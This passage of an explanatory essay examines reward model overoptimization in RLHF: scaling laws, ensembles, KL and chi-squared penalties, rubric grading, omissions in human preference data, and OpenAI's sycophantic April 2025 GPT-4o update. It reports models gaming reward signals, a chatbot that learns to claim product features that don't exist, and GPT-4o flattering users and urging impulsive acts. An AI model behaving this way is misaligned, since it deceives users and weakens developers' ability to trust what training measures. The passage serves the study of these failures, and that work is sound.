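Most of the gain comes from the first ten samples, and the decline after the peak is slow. The curve for reinforcement learning falls even more slowly, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at which it peaks. Neither curve can stay accurate as KL keeps growing, because both fall without limit, but there are only finitely many answers of a given length, so one of them must have the lowest gold score.

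### What moved the peak

Larger reward models had smaller values of *b*. In the invented example, halving *b* would double the gain at the peak and move the peak from about 150 samples to 24 million. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000.

The size of the language model mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger model gained less because its answers were better to begin with. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold score at any given KL, so it worked much like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

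KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods optimize. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same gain. A model can increase KL without optimizing anything by changing its wording in ways that affect neither score. A small, well-targeted change can also alter behavior greatly while adding little KL. A KL limit that is safe for one method therefore can't be assumed safe for another.

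The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train the language model directly on people's comparisons, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, and correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

### What the gold model cannot detect

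Random error alone would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any proxy gain is then real, so the gold score still rises, but more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy would keep giving longer answers higher scores even when they were already far too long. Gao and colleagues also compare the fall to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, since the proxy may not depend on some feature that matters.

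New labels help with this type of error. If developers collect new comparisons and train a new reward model at *k* evenly spaced points, the fitted curve for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of *b* · *d* · ln *k*. The prediction assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same each time.

But the gold model is itself a learned reward model. If its score didn't depend on honesty, small models trained on its choices would learn nothing about honesty, and optimization could make the answers less honest without moving either curve. The experiment measures how badly a small network copies a larger one, so it can't detect anything that both lack. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between the labels and what people want would cause further overoptimization that their setup doesn't capture. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a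 ball.

The gold score can also overstate a decline, because the 6-billion-parameter network that produces it makes mistakes too when answers are unlike those it was trained on.

### Five reward models instead of one

If different reward models make different mistakes, combining them should make each mistake harder to exploit. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with sets of five reward models trained on the same data but with different random seeds. They also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

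The study compared averaging the five reward models' scores with two more cautious rules, taking the lowest score and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose four models score a bad answer at 1 and the fifth scores it at 6, while all five score a better answer at 1.5. Averaging ranks the bad answer higher, by 2 to 1.5. Both cautious rules rank the better answer higher, because it stays at 1.5 while the bad answer gets 1 under the lowest-score rule and 0 when half the variance is subtracted.

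With the flipped labels, averaging still led to overoptimization, but neither cautious rule did in best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 samples (about 8.4 nats). The final gold score was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

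None of these rules helps when the models all make the same error. If all five models score the bad answer at 6, the average is 6, the lowest score is 6, and there is no variance to subtract. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several such shared errors in reward models trained on real human data. They trained five language models from scratch, differing only in their random seeds, and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar comparisons, but two from different language models disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 answers was best.

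This variety made ensembles useful. When a single reward model selected the best of *n* sampled summaries, a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to an ordinary one 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models that shared a language model, and to 90% with five that did not.

Reinforcement learning against the ensembles still led to strange patterns in the outputs. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length. In another task, the score measured only whether the source text supported the summary, and training made the summaries shorter and rapidly reduced the share that contained numbers. A vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong, and the score didn't measure whether the summary was informative.

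Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models in an ensemble disagree usefully about borderline cases but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction once answers move far from the training data. An attribute missing from the data, such as honesty, is a harder problem because it may have no effect on any of the five networks' scores, in which case taking the lowest score doesn't account for it either.

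### When a KL penalty protects true utility

Developers more often rely on a KL penalty. Whether it protects true utility depends on whether the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed or light-tailed, a distinction Kwa and colleagues drew. Strictly, errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above *t* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function as *t* grows.

Suppose that the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³ for large *t*. About one original answer in a billion then has an error above 1,000. Raising the share of such answers to 1% increases the average score by about 10 or more but adds only 0.15 nats of KL divergence. With errors above a million, a share of 0.001% gives the same increase and adds only 0.0003 nats. A language model can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL penalty, however heavily the developers weight it. If the chance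 of an error above *t* were instead *e*^−*t*, a light tail, the same two changes would add 9.9 and 10 nats, so using larger errors would not reduce the KL divergence.

Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed case "catastrophic Goodhart", but they define the term as ending up with a model no better than the original. If true utility is light-tailed, such a tiny KL divergence from the original model can hardly change average utility. The developers lose the improvement they were training for. That is much less than the loss of nearly all value in the fragility argument, though rare answers with enormous errors could still do serious harm in individual conversations.

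Besides examining the spread of ordinary scores, Kwa and colleagues searched directly for high-scoring answers, using an algorithm that adjusts a string of text to raise its score in a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, but the language model would have written it with a probability of only about *e*^−1340. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 while adding over 13 nats of KL divergence from the original language model. The search therefore found nothing worth exploiting, though a better search might find better strings.

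This makes the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiment harder to explain, unless the proxy's errors depend on answer quality, as Kwa and colleagues suspect. Even a dependence that looks fairly harmless is enough to cause a decline. Suppose the proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly right and makes random errors, which average zero, only on mediocre ones. A search for the highest score then eventually returns almost only overrated mediocre answers.

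### Correlation with true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that people choose a proxy because it goes with what they want in ordinary situations. It therefore requires a proxy to have a positive correlation *r* with the true reward across the behavior of some base policy, such as typical human drivers or a language model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below what the base policy achieved. By this standard, the best-of-60,000 sampling in the table above is not hacking, since the gold score is still 0.66 above where it started, although it is clearly overoptimization.

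To prevent hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ *P*(*x*)²/*Q*(*x*) − 1

The KL and χ² penalties differ most for rare answers that become much more common. In the heavy-tailed example, training raised the probability of a group of answers from one in a billion to 1%. The KL was 0.15 nats, but χ² is at least 0.01²/10^−9, or 100,000. A strategy that incurs very little KL penalty therefore incurs an extremely large χ² penalty.

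The chi-squared divergence also gives a guarantee. With gains in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) · χ²)) / *r*

For *r* = 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.63 if χ² is 1 and at least 0.14 if χ² is 4. If χ² is above about 5.3, the formula doesn't guarantee any true gain. Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the penalty to the situations a system ends up in instead of the actions it takes, because a small turn of a steering wheel can put a car in a new situation. This prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty in all four of their tests, which were simulations of traffic, epidemics and insulin dosing and a language model trained with RLHF.

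Developers who don't know the true reward can't calculate *r*, so they have to guess how strong the penalty should be. A proxy can also correlate highly with the true reward but omit part of it. If nearly all of the original model's answers are honest, differences in honesty explain very little of the variation in their quality, and a proxy that ignores honesty could still have a correlation of 0.99. The guarantee would hold, but only for small departures from the original model.

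### Larger and reasoning reward models

The 2022 experiments used small networks by today's standards. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion, sampled up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The highest achievable gold score rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This curve fit very well with noise-free labels, but with noisy labels the plain logarithm fit about as well.

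More data therefore raises the peak, but with steeply diminishing returns. On the fitted curve, a 500-fold increase from 300,000 to 150 million comparisons would add only about three quarters as much as the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000. In a simplified mathematical model, this happens because no method can do better than average, in expectation, with answers that don't appear in any comparison, and the best of *m* random answers improves only with the square root of ln *m*. The useful KL budget in this model grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify roughly ten times as many samples in best-of-*n*. The model treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, whereas real reward models generalize between similar answers, which can help or hurt.

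Many newer reward models are language models that read two answers and write down which is better, some after reasoning at length. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with and without this reasoning, as judges of short stories. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs.

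At every size, the reasoning judges matched the gold model's choices more often on a fixed set of human stories. But when the judges were used to train a language model to write stories, those that answered immediately led to a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight settings. The rating also fell less after the peak, by 60 points on average compared with 130 for reasoning judges. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a version rated 130 points higher wins 68% of comparisons and one rated 60 points higher wins 59%. The two types of judge were trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause of the difference.

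Even among reasoning judges, higher accuracy did not always help. A judge that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time on the fixed stories trained a better writer than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. Static accuracy is measured on stories that people wrote, but optimization produces stories that are new to both judges.

The judge's size affected how high the rating peaked more than when it peaked. With an immediate-answer judge of the same size, a 4-billion-parameter language model peaked at a rating of 1488 at step 420. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 1719 at step 430, close to the end of the recorded training. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest language model peaked at about step 130, the next largest at about step 320, and the two smallest near the end. This differs from the 2022 result that larger language models peak at the same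 KL as smaller ones, though training steps and KL are different measures.

Letting the language model move further from its starting point can still be worthwhile. When Raychev and colleagues cut the weight that holds it near that point from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1122, so the runs at 0.1 had optimized too little.

The gold model also misses repetition across stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories written at the peak began with the same line. The judge can't detect this because it compares only two stories at a time, much as the image scores missed variety across a set. The ranking itself is also in doubt. A different judge with 235 billion parameters compared the best stories from the two types of training and preferred those from the immediate-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

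### Grading against a written rubric

Developers increasingly replace an overall score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. For a medical question, the criteria might include naming a drug's side effects and advising the patient to see a doctor. A language model checks the answer against each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. This makes the objective easier for people to inspect, but it brings back the written list of values that learning from comparisons was supposed to avoid.

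A rubric can fail because the grader applies it badly or because it leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a much more accurate one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the grading.

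With the weak grader, the reward kept rising after the panel's score leveled off. Among the medical criteria for which the model newly earned credit, the share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical mistakes were giving credit for only one of two required facts or for something an answer only implied.

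On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

A weak grader's mistakes bias the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as the true reward plus bias plus random noise, and defines hacking as training that increases the bias. In *MetaRubric* (2026), training on HealthBench raised the reward from GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini, but three stronger judges found that the answers met less of the rubric overall. The weaker graders often gave credit when the required content was entirely missing.

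Mahmoud and colleagues' more important result concerns the strong grader. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The table shows how their ratings changed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Change after training |
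|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and under 9% to things it should avoid, such as errors. During training, the share of desired content that answers included rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of faults they avoided fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew much longer and contained more false claims. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble.

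The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, since nobody retrained the model with the missing criteria added. The judges are also language models, which may share a bias against long answers. But the pattern is close to what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts, even though training stopped well short of the limit and the neglected attributes still had a little weight. The steady rise on HealthBench is also less reassuring, because about three quarters of the weight in its rubrics goes to content that should be present, and judges without a rubric again rated the trained model's answers worse. A better grader reduced but did not eliminate the loss in overall quality, which fell from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

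Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without the expensive panel. They compare how the model answers with and without the rubric in view. The two sets of answers grew more alike during training, and with the weak grader they stopped converging at about the time the panel's score peaked. The method can't detect a criterion missing from the rubric, because the panel's score uses the same rubric.

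How the criteria are combined matters too. Suppose that telling a patient to call an ambulance is worth 5 points and fifteen minor details are worth 1 point each. An answer that includes every detail but not the ambulance earns 75% of the points, while one that includes the ambulance and five details earns 50%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that models learn to make this kind of trade. Their answers covered more of the criteria but became less appropriate than the untrained model's, as judged by criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. Grouping criteria that must all be met together made the answers more appropriate without reducing coverage. This works like multiplying values instead of adding them, because failing one criterion cancels the credit for the others in its group.

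*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each step, which makes it harder for a model to raise its score by exploiting a few criteria that the grader checks badly. This does not add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

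## What human preference data leaves out

Even a gold model like the one Gao and colleagues used can miss a value, because the human comparisons it was trained on may leave that value out. The text may not show the outcome people care about, raters may notice a difference but choose on other grounds, or a majority may outvote the raters who care about the value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about subset proxies applies only to an attribute that has no effect on the score, and not all of these gaps meet that condition.

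### Consequences after the conversation

Raters usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it. If a chatbot recommends a television, they can tell whether the advice sounds helpful, but not whether the buyer will still be happy a month later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of judging this early, using a shopping chatbot that could look up product features the customer could not see. They trained one version on ratings given right after each conversation and another on ratings given once the rater had also learned how the purchase turned out. During training, a larger language model played the customers and raters and simulated the outcomes.

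Two hundred people then tested the two versions. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about features and prices before deciding whether to buy. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product. The researchers scored true utility as −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on the price.

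| Result with human customers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two groups were about equally satisfied at first, so developers could not have told from immediate ratings which chatbot was better. In separate runs with simulated customers, more training on immediate ratings kept raising satisfaction while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked.

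A television's real resolution is an omitted attribute in the strict sense, because two televisions with the same description get the same score even if their resolutions differ. Pretraining may give a reward model enough medical knowledge to mark down advice that would make someone ill, but not knowledge of what a particular shop has in stock or how a particular user's life will go next year.

Liang and colleagues instead add simulated outcomes to the data. These outcomes can be wrong, but the simulation can leave out what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot cannot make a bad purchase look good by describing it more warmly.

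Their method covers only the user. Someone who asks for a persuasive letter falsely accusing a neighbor of theft may be pleased with it for years, but nobody asks the neighbor to rate it. Developers can ask raters to consider such harms. In HH-RLHF, a widely used Anthropic dataset, raters compared answers for helpfulness in one half of the data and for harmlessness in the other. The reward model's score can then reflect only the harm that raters could guess from the text.

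### What raters notice and what they reward

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) was an early audit of which values appear in human preference data. The researchers labeled 6,501 items from HH-RLHF by hand, giving each the value that best described it. They labeled about 37% as seeking information for a practical purpose and 31% as wisdom or knowledge. Well-being and peace accounted for 6%, and justice and human or animal rights for 3%.

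We can infer little from these shares about what a reward model would learn. Obi and colleagues labeled both the answers that raters chose and those they rejected, so an item could count toward justice's share even if the raters had picked the unjust answer. Also, if the sample is typical, a value with a 3% share would still appear in about 5,000 of the dataset's roughly 169,000 comparisons.

A newer audit, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), calls a preference measurable if the two answers in a pair differ in the relevant way, and expressed if that difference predicts which answer people choose. The researchers trained a small network to describe the difference between two answers using about four of 32 features, and had a language model put each feature into words. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding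 length constant. The table gives some of these estimates in percentage points. LMArena is a website where users compare chatbots, and Community Alignment is a dataset of comparisons from five countries.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Claims it can generate images instead of saying it can't | −3 |
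| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

The claim about generating images comes closest to something raters see but ignore. If the claim was usually false, LMArena's users cared far less about honesty on this point than about formatting. These correlations don't prove that a feature caused anyone's choice, but a reward model can learn a correlation whatever its cause.

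Human preference data can also teach a reward model to count safety against an answer. When one answer refused a toxic request and the other complied, LMArena's users overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on this data, and it got 8.9% on a safety test. Random guessing gets 25% on that test, and a reward model that ignored safety would get about the same. After the researchers reversed the choice in 1,000 of the worst comparisons, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the test's other subjects.

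The annotators seem to have marked sustainability down because it was irrelevant to the questions, rather than because they were indifferent to the environment. Three quarters of them described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. A reward model could wrongly extend that penalty to questions where sustainability is relevant, even though nobody's values were missing or outvoted.

The audit can't show that an attribute is absent from the preference data. Its features captured about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, so much of what such models learn remains undescribed. Movva and colleagues also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, so the results don't show how strongly people reward correctness.

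### When the majority prefers a false answer

Suppose someone asks whether a business plan will work, and 60% of raters prefer a warm answer that falsely says yes, while 40% prefer a plain answer that truthfully says no. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting reward model scores the false answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Asking more people would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the gap.

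Optimization then magnifies the majority's preference. Suppose the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer. Under the exact solution for reinforcement learning with a Kullback–Leibler penalty of weight β, it gives the false answer 60% of the time if β is 1 and 98% of the time if β is 0.1. In the second case, fewer than 2% of users would get the true answer, although 40% of raters preferred it.

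Human preference data still contain information about truth. Suppose that when two answers are equally warm, 90% of raters choose the true one, which gives it a lead of ln 9 ≈ 2.20. A score that adds the two attributes would then give 2.20 points for truth and 2.60 for warmth, so an answer with both would score highest. The score is a tradeoff proxy, and it favors a false answer only when no true answer is warm enough to outscore it. Those conversations may be the ones where truth matters most. Excessive agreement did reach the public in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

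Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is not part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they follow. They prove that standard training combines these influences by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers compared equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

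The next table adds a curt true answer to the example. The 60% rank the warm false answer first, the plain true one second and the curt one last. The 40% rank the plain true answer first, the curt one second and the false one last. The final column gives the best-fitting scores, with the warm false answer's score set to zero.

| Answer | Beats warm false | Beats plain true | Beats curt true | Borda count | Fitted score |
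|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm false | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Plain true | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Curt true | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | −1.24 |

The plain true answer now scores highest, although 60% of raters still prefer the warm false one in a direct comparison. It scores highest because raters always prefer it to the curt answer. So a reward model's ranking depends on which other answers happen to be in the data, not just on what people want.

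Raters can also exploit this rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely ranked the plain true answer last, its Borda count would drop to 0.40 and the warm false answer would win again.

Borda counts don't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-advice chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most customers prefer answers that don't discuss the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, and 20% gain 100 because they can now afford college. The average gain is 19.2. If the 20% gained only 1 unit each, the average would be a loss of 0.6, but everyone would still prefer the same answers. No training method that uses only these comparisons can tell the two situations apart.

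The rule also has advantages. A small group can't dominate the score just by having extreme preferences. If hidden context acts like random noise that affects every answer in a similar way, the learned ranking usually matches the ranking by average utility.

Developers can at least detect some disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, in which raters judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the data given to the models didn't show which. On prompts written to trick chatbots into harmful answers, a model trained on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained on harmlessness and 25% for one trained on both. They then trained a version on both that estimated a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the low end of the range. This version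 preferred the harmful answer for 13% of the prompts, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

Mixing datasets creates the same problem on a larger scale. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit and LMArena users liked flippant jokes, whereas HH-RLHF's raters disliked them. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 48 points, although an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. A reward model adjusted to each person's taste in formatting predicted their choices slightly better. Such tailoring is a fairly safe way to serve a minority, but doing the same for political or factual claims could give people a chatbot that only confirms what they already think.

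### Answers that nobody offers

Someone who writes to a chatbot about a bereavement might want comfort that draws on religious faith. If all the answers they can choose from are secular, the data will not show that they wanted this.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how often this happens. They recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to differ in values. Most of the prompts concerned two contrasts that the World Values Survey has found to divide people around the world. One is between traditional or religious values and secular, rational ones. The other is between "survival" values (economic and physical security) and individual self-expression.

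The researchers found wide variation in preferences among people in every country, but not among the 21 language models they tested. In English, nearly all of the models' answers leaned toward secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. Only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that favored survival values. The skew was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

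Some skew was present before developers did much fine-tuning. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (*AI and Ethics*, 2026) examined a 2021 version of GPT-3. When researchers asked the model to summarize texts from different cultures, it recast Australia's gun laws as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control. Its summaries of United Nations documents stayed closer to the original values. The model is far too old to show how current ones behave.

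The narrow range of answers limits what training can achieve. Zhang and colleagues used an AI judge to pick the answer in each pair that better fit a given value, such as traditionalism, and then trained models on those choices. With ordinary answers, even ones from 21 different models, the trained models expressed the value barely more often than the originals. The researchers then had a single model write four answers that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and models trained on choices among these answers beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same judge chose the training answers and evaluated the results, so these figures measure how well models learn the judge's idea of a value, which may differ from what people mean by it.

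This is good evidence that the models already knew about traditional values but seldom expressed them by default. It also shows that developers can reduce the gap. Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. But a majority can still outvote a minority if developers fit one score for everyone, even with more varied answers and raters. The dataset therefore records who made each choice and includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, so researchers can study disagreements and try other ways of combining preferences.

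### What pretraining fills in

If the comparisons never test a value, the reward model keeps whatever it inherited on that value from the language model it was built on. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had ten open reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored forms of "love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest.

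The lowest scores were more worrying, because they went not only to slurs and words for violence but also to ordinary words for minority groups, including "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that the models learned to penalize such words because they appear mostly in answers that raters rejected as harmful.

Researchers also compared reward models with a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas. On average, a reward model put about 65% of pairs in the same order as the users did, when chance would give 50%. Two reward models agreed on about 78%. Out of roughly 7,500 items, users ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The site's users were not a representative sample, and the models were scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, to which a group's name is an odd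 answer. A low score for the name alone doesn't show how a model would score a full answer about that group. Still, it's hard to see why anyone would want a reward model to rank the group so low.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) scored words on 54 versions of the question, half about something good and half about something bad, to find out how much of the difference between "love" and "freedom" came from pretraining. For the positive questions, reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. The original Llama and Gemma language models differed in the same way in how likely they were to produce these words, even before any training to follow instructions.

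Christian and colleagues then trained new reward models on both bases with the same data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In a separate series with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data narrowed the gap further, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000. But reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

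This is the best available evidence on whether pretraining supplies what comparisons lack. Pretraining does supply something, so a reward model probably puts some weight on most familiar values even if no rater ever had to choose between them. But the inherited weight can be wrong, and it varies with the base model. The experiments covered only one-word answers about achievement and relationships, so they don't show how much weight on honesty carries over from pretraining, or whether it would persist under strong optimization.

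## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model was so sycophantic (quick to flatter users and agree with them) that OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI had trained the update partly on ratings from ChatGPT users, so this is a rare public example of a reward based on broad human data going wrong in a product. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29.

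OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. The account said that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Willison (2025), who had found the first account thin, compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become too fawning.

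### What changed in training

OpenAI trains these updates by reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

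Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment, and neither account gives the weights of the reward signals.

Reward changes that pass separate tests can fail together, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an honest answer and a flattering one are equally likely before training, and the honest answer's total score is 0.25 higher. Under the exact solution for reinforcement learning with a Kullback–Leibler penalty of weight β = 0.05, the trained model gives the honest answer 99% of the time. Now suppose three changes to the reward each cut the honest answer's lead by 0.1. With any one change, the model still gives the honest answer 95% of the time, but with all three, the honest answer scores 0.05 lower than the flattering one and the model gives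 it only 27% of the time.

### What the release tests found

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the staff said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users had reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

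The user trial was weak evidence because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get more thumbs up. The results would probably have looked good whether the answers had become more useful or only more flattering. Gao and colleagues' gold model has a similar limitation, since it can't detect an error it shares with the proxy.

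OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Absent, outweighed or unmeasured?

OpenAI's account suggests that the reward was not a subset proxy that left out honesty altogether. The reward signals included correctness and adherence to the Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, and the main signal had restrained sycophancy before the update. Even the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings carry some information about honesty, because people often click thumbs down when an answer is wrong.

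The new reward mix is better described as a tradeoff proxy, because it still counted honesty but gave too much weight to approval, much as a majority of raters can outvote those who prefer a true answer. The evidence for this is OpenAI's cautious judgment. The company published no comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change that signal caused.

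The thumbs signal may also have completely omitted whether the advice worked. People usually click before they have acted on an answer, and OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Like the early ratings of the shopping chatbot, these clicks can't distinguish pleasant advice that works from pleasant advice that later fails, unless something in the answer reveals the difference.

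OpenAI says outright that it had no test for sycophancy, so this failure of monitoring is the best-supported part of the diagnosis. It explains why OpenAI released a sycophantic model, but not why training produced one.

### How often models take the user's side

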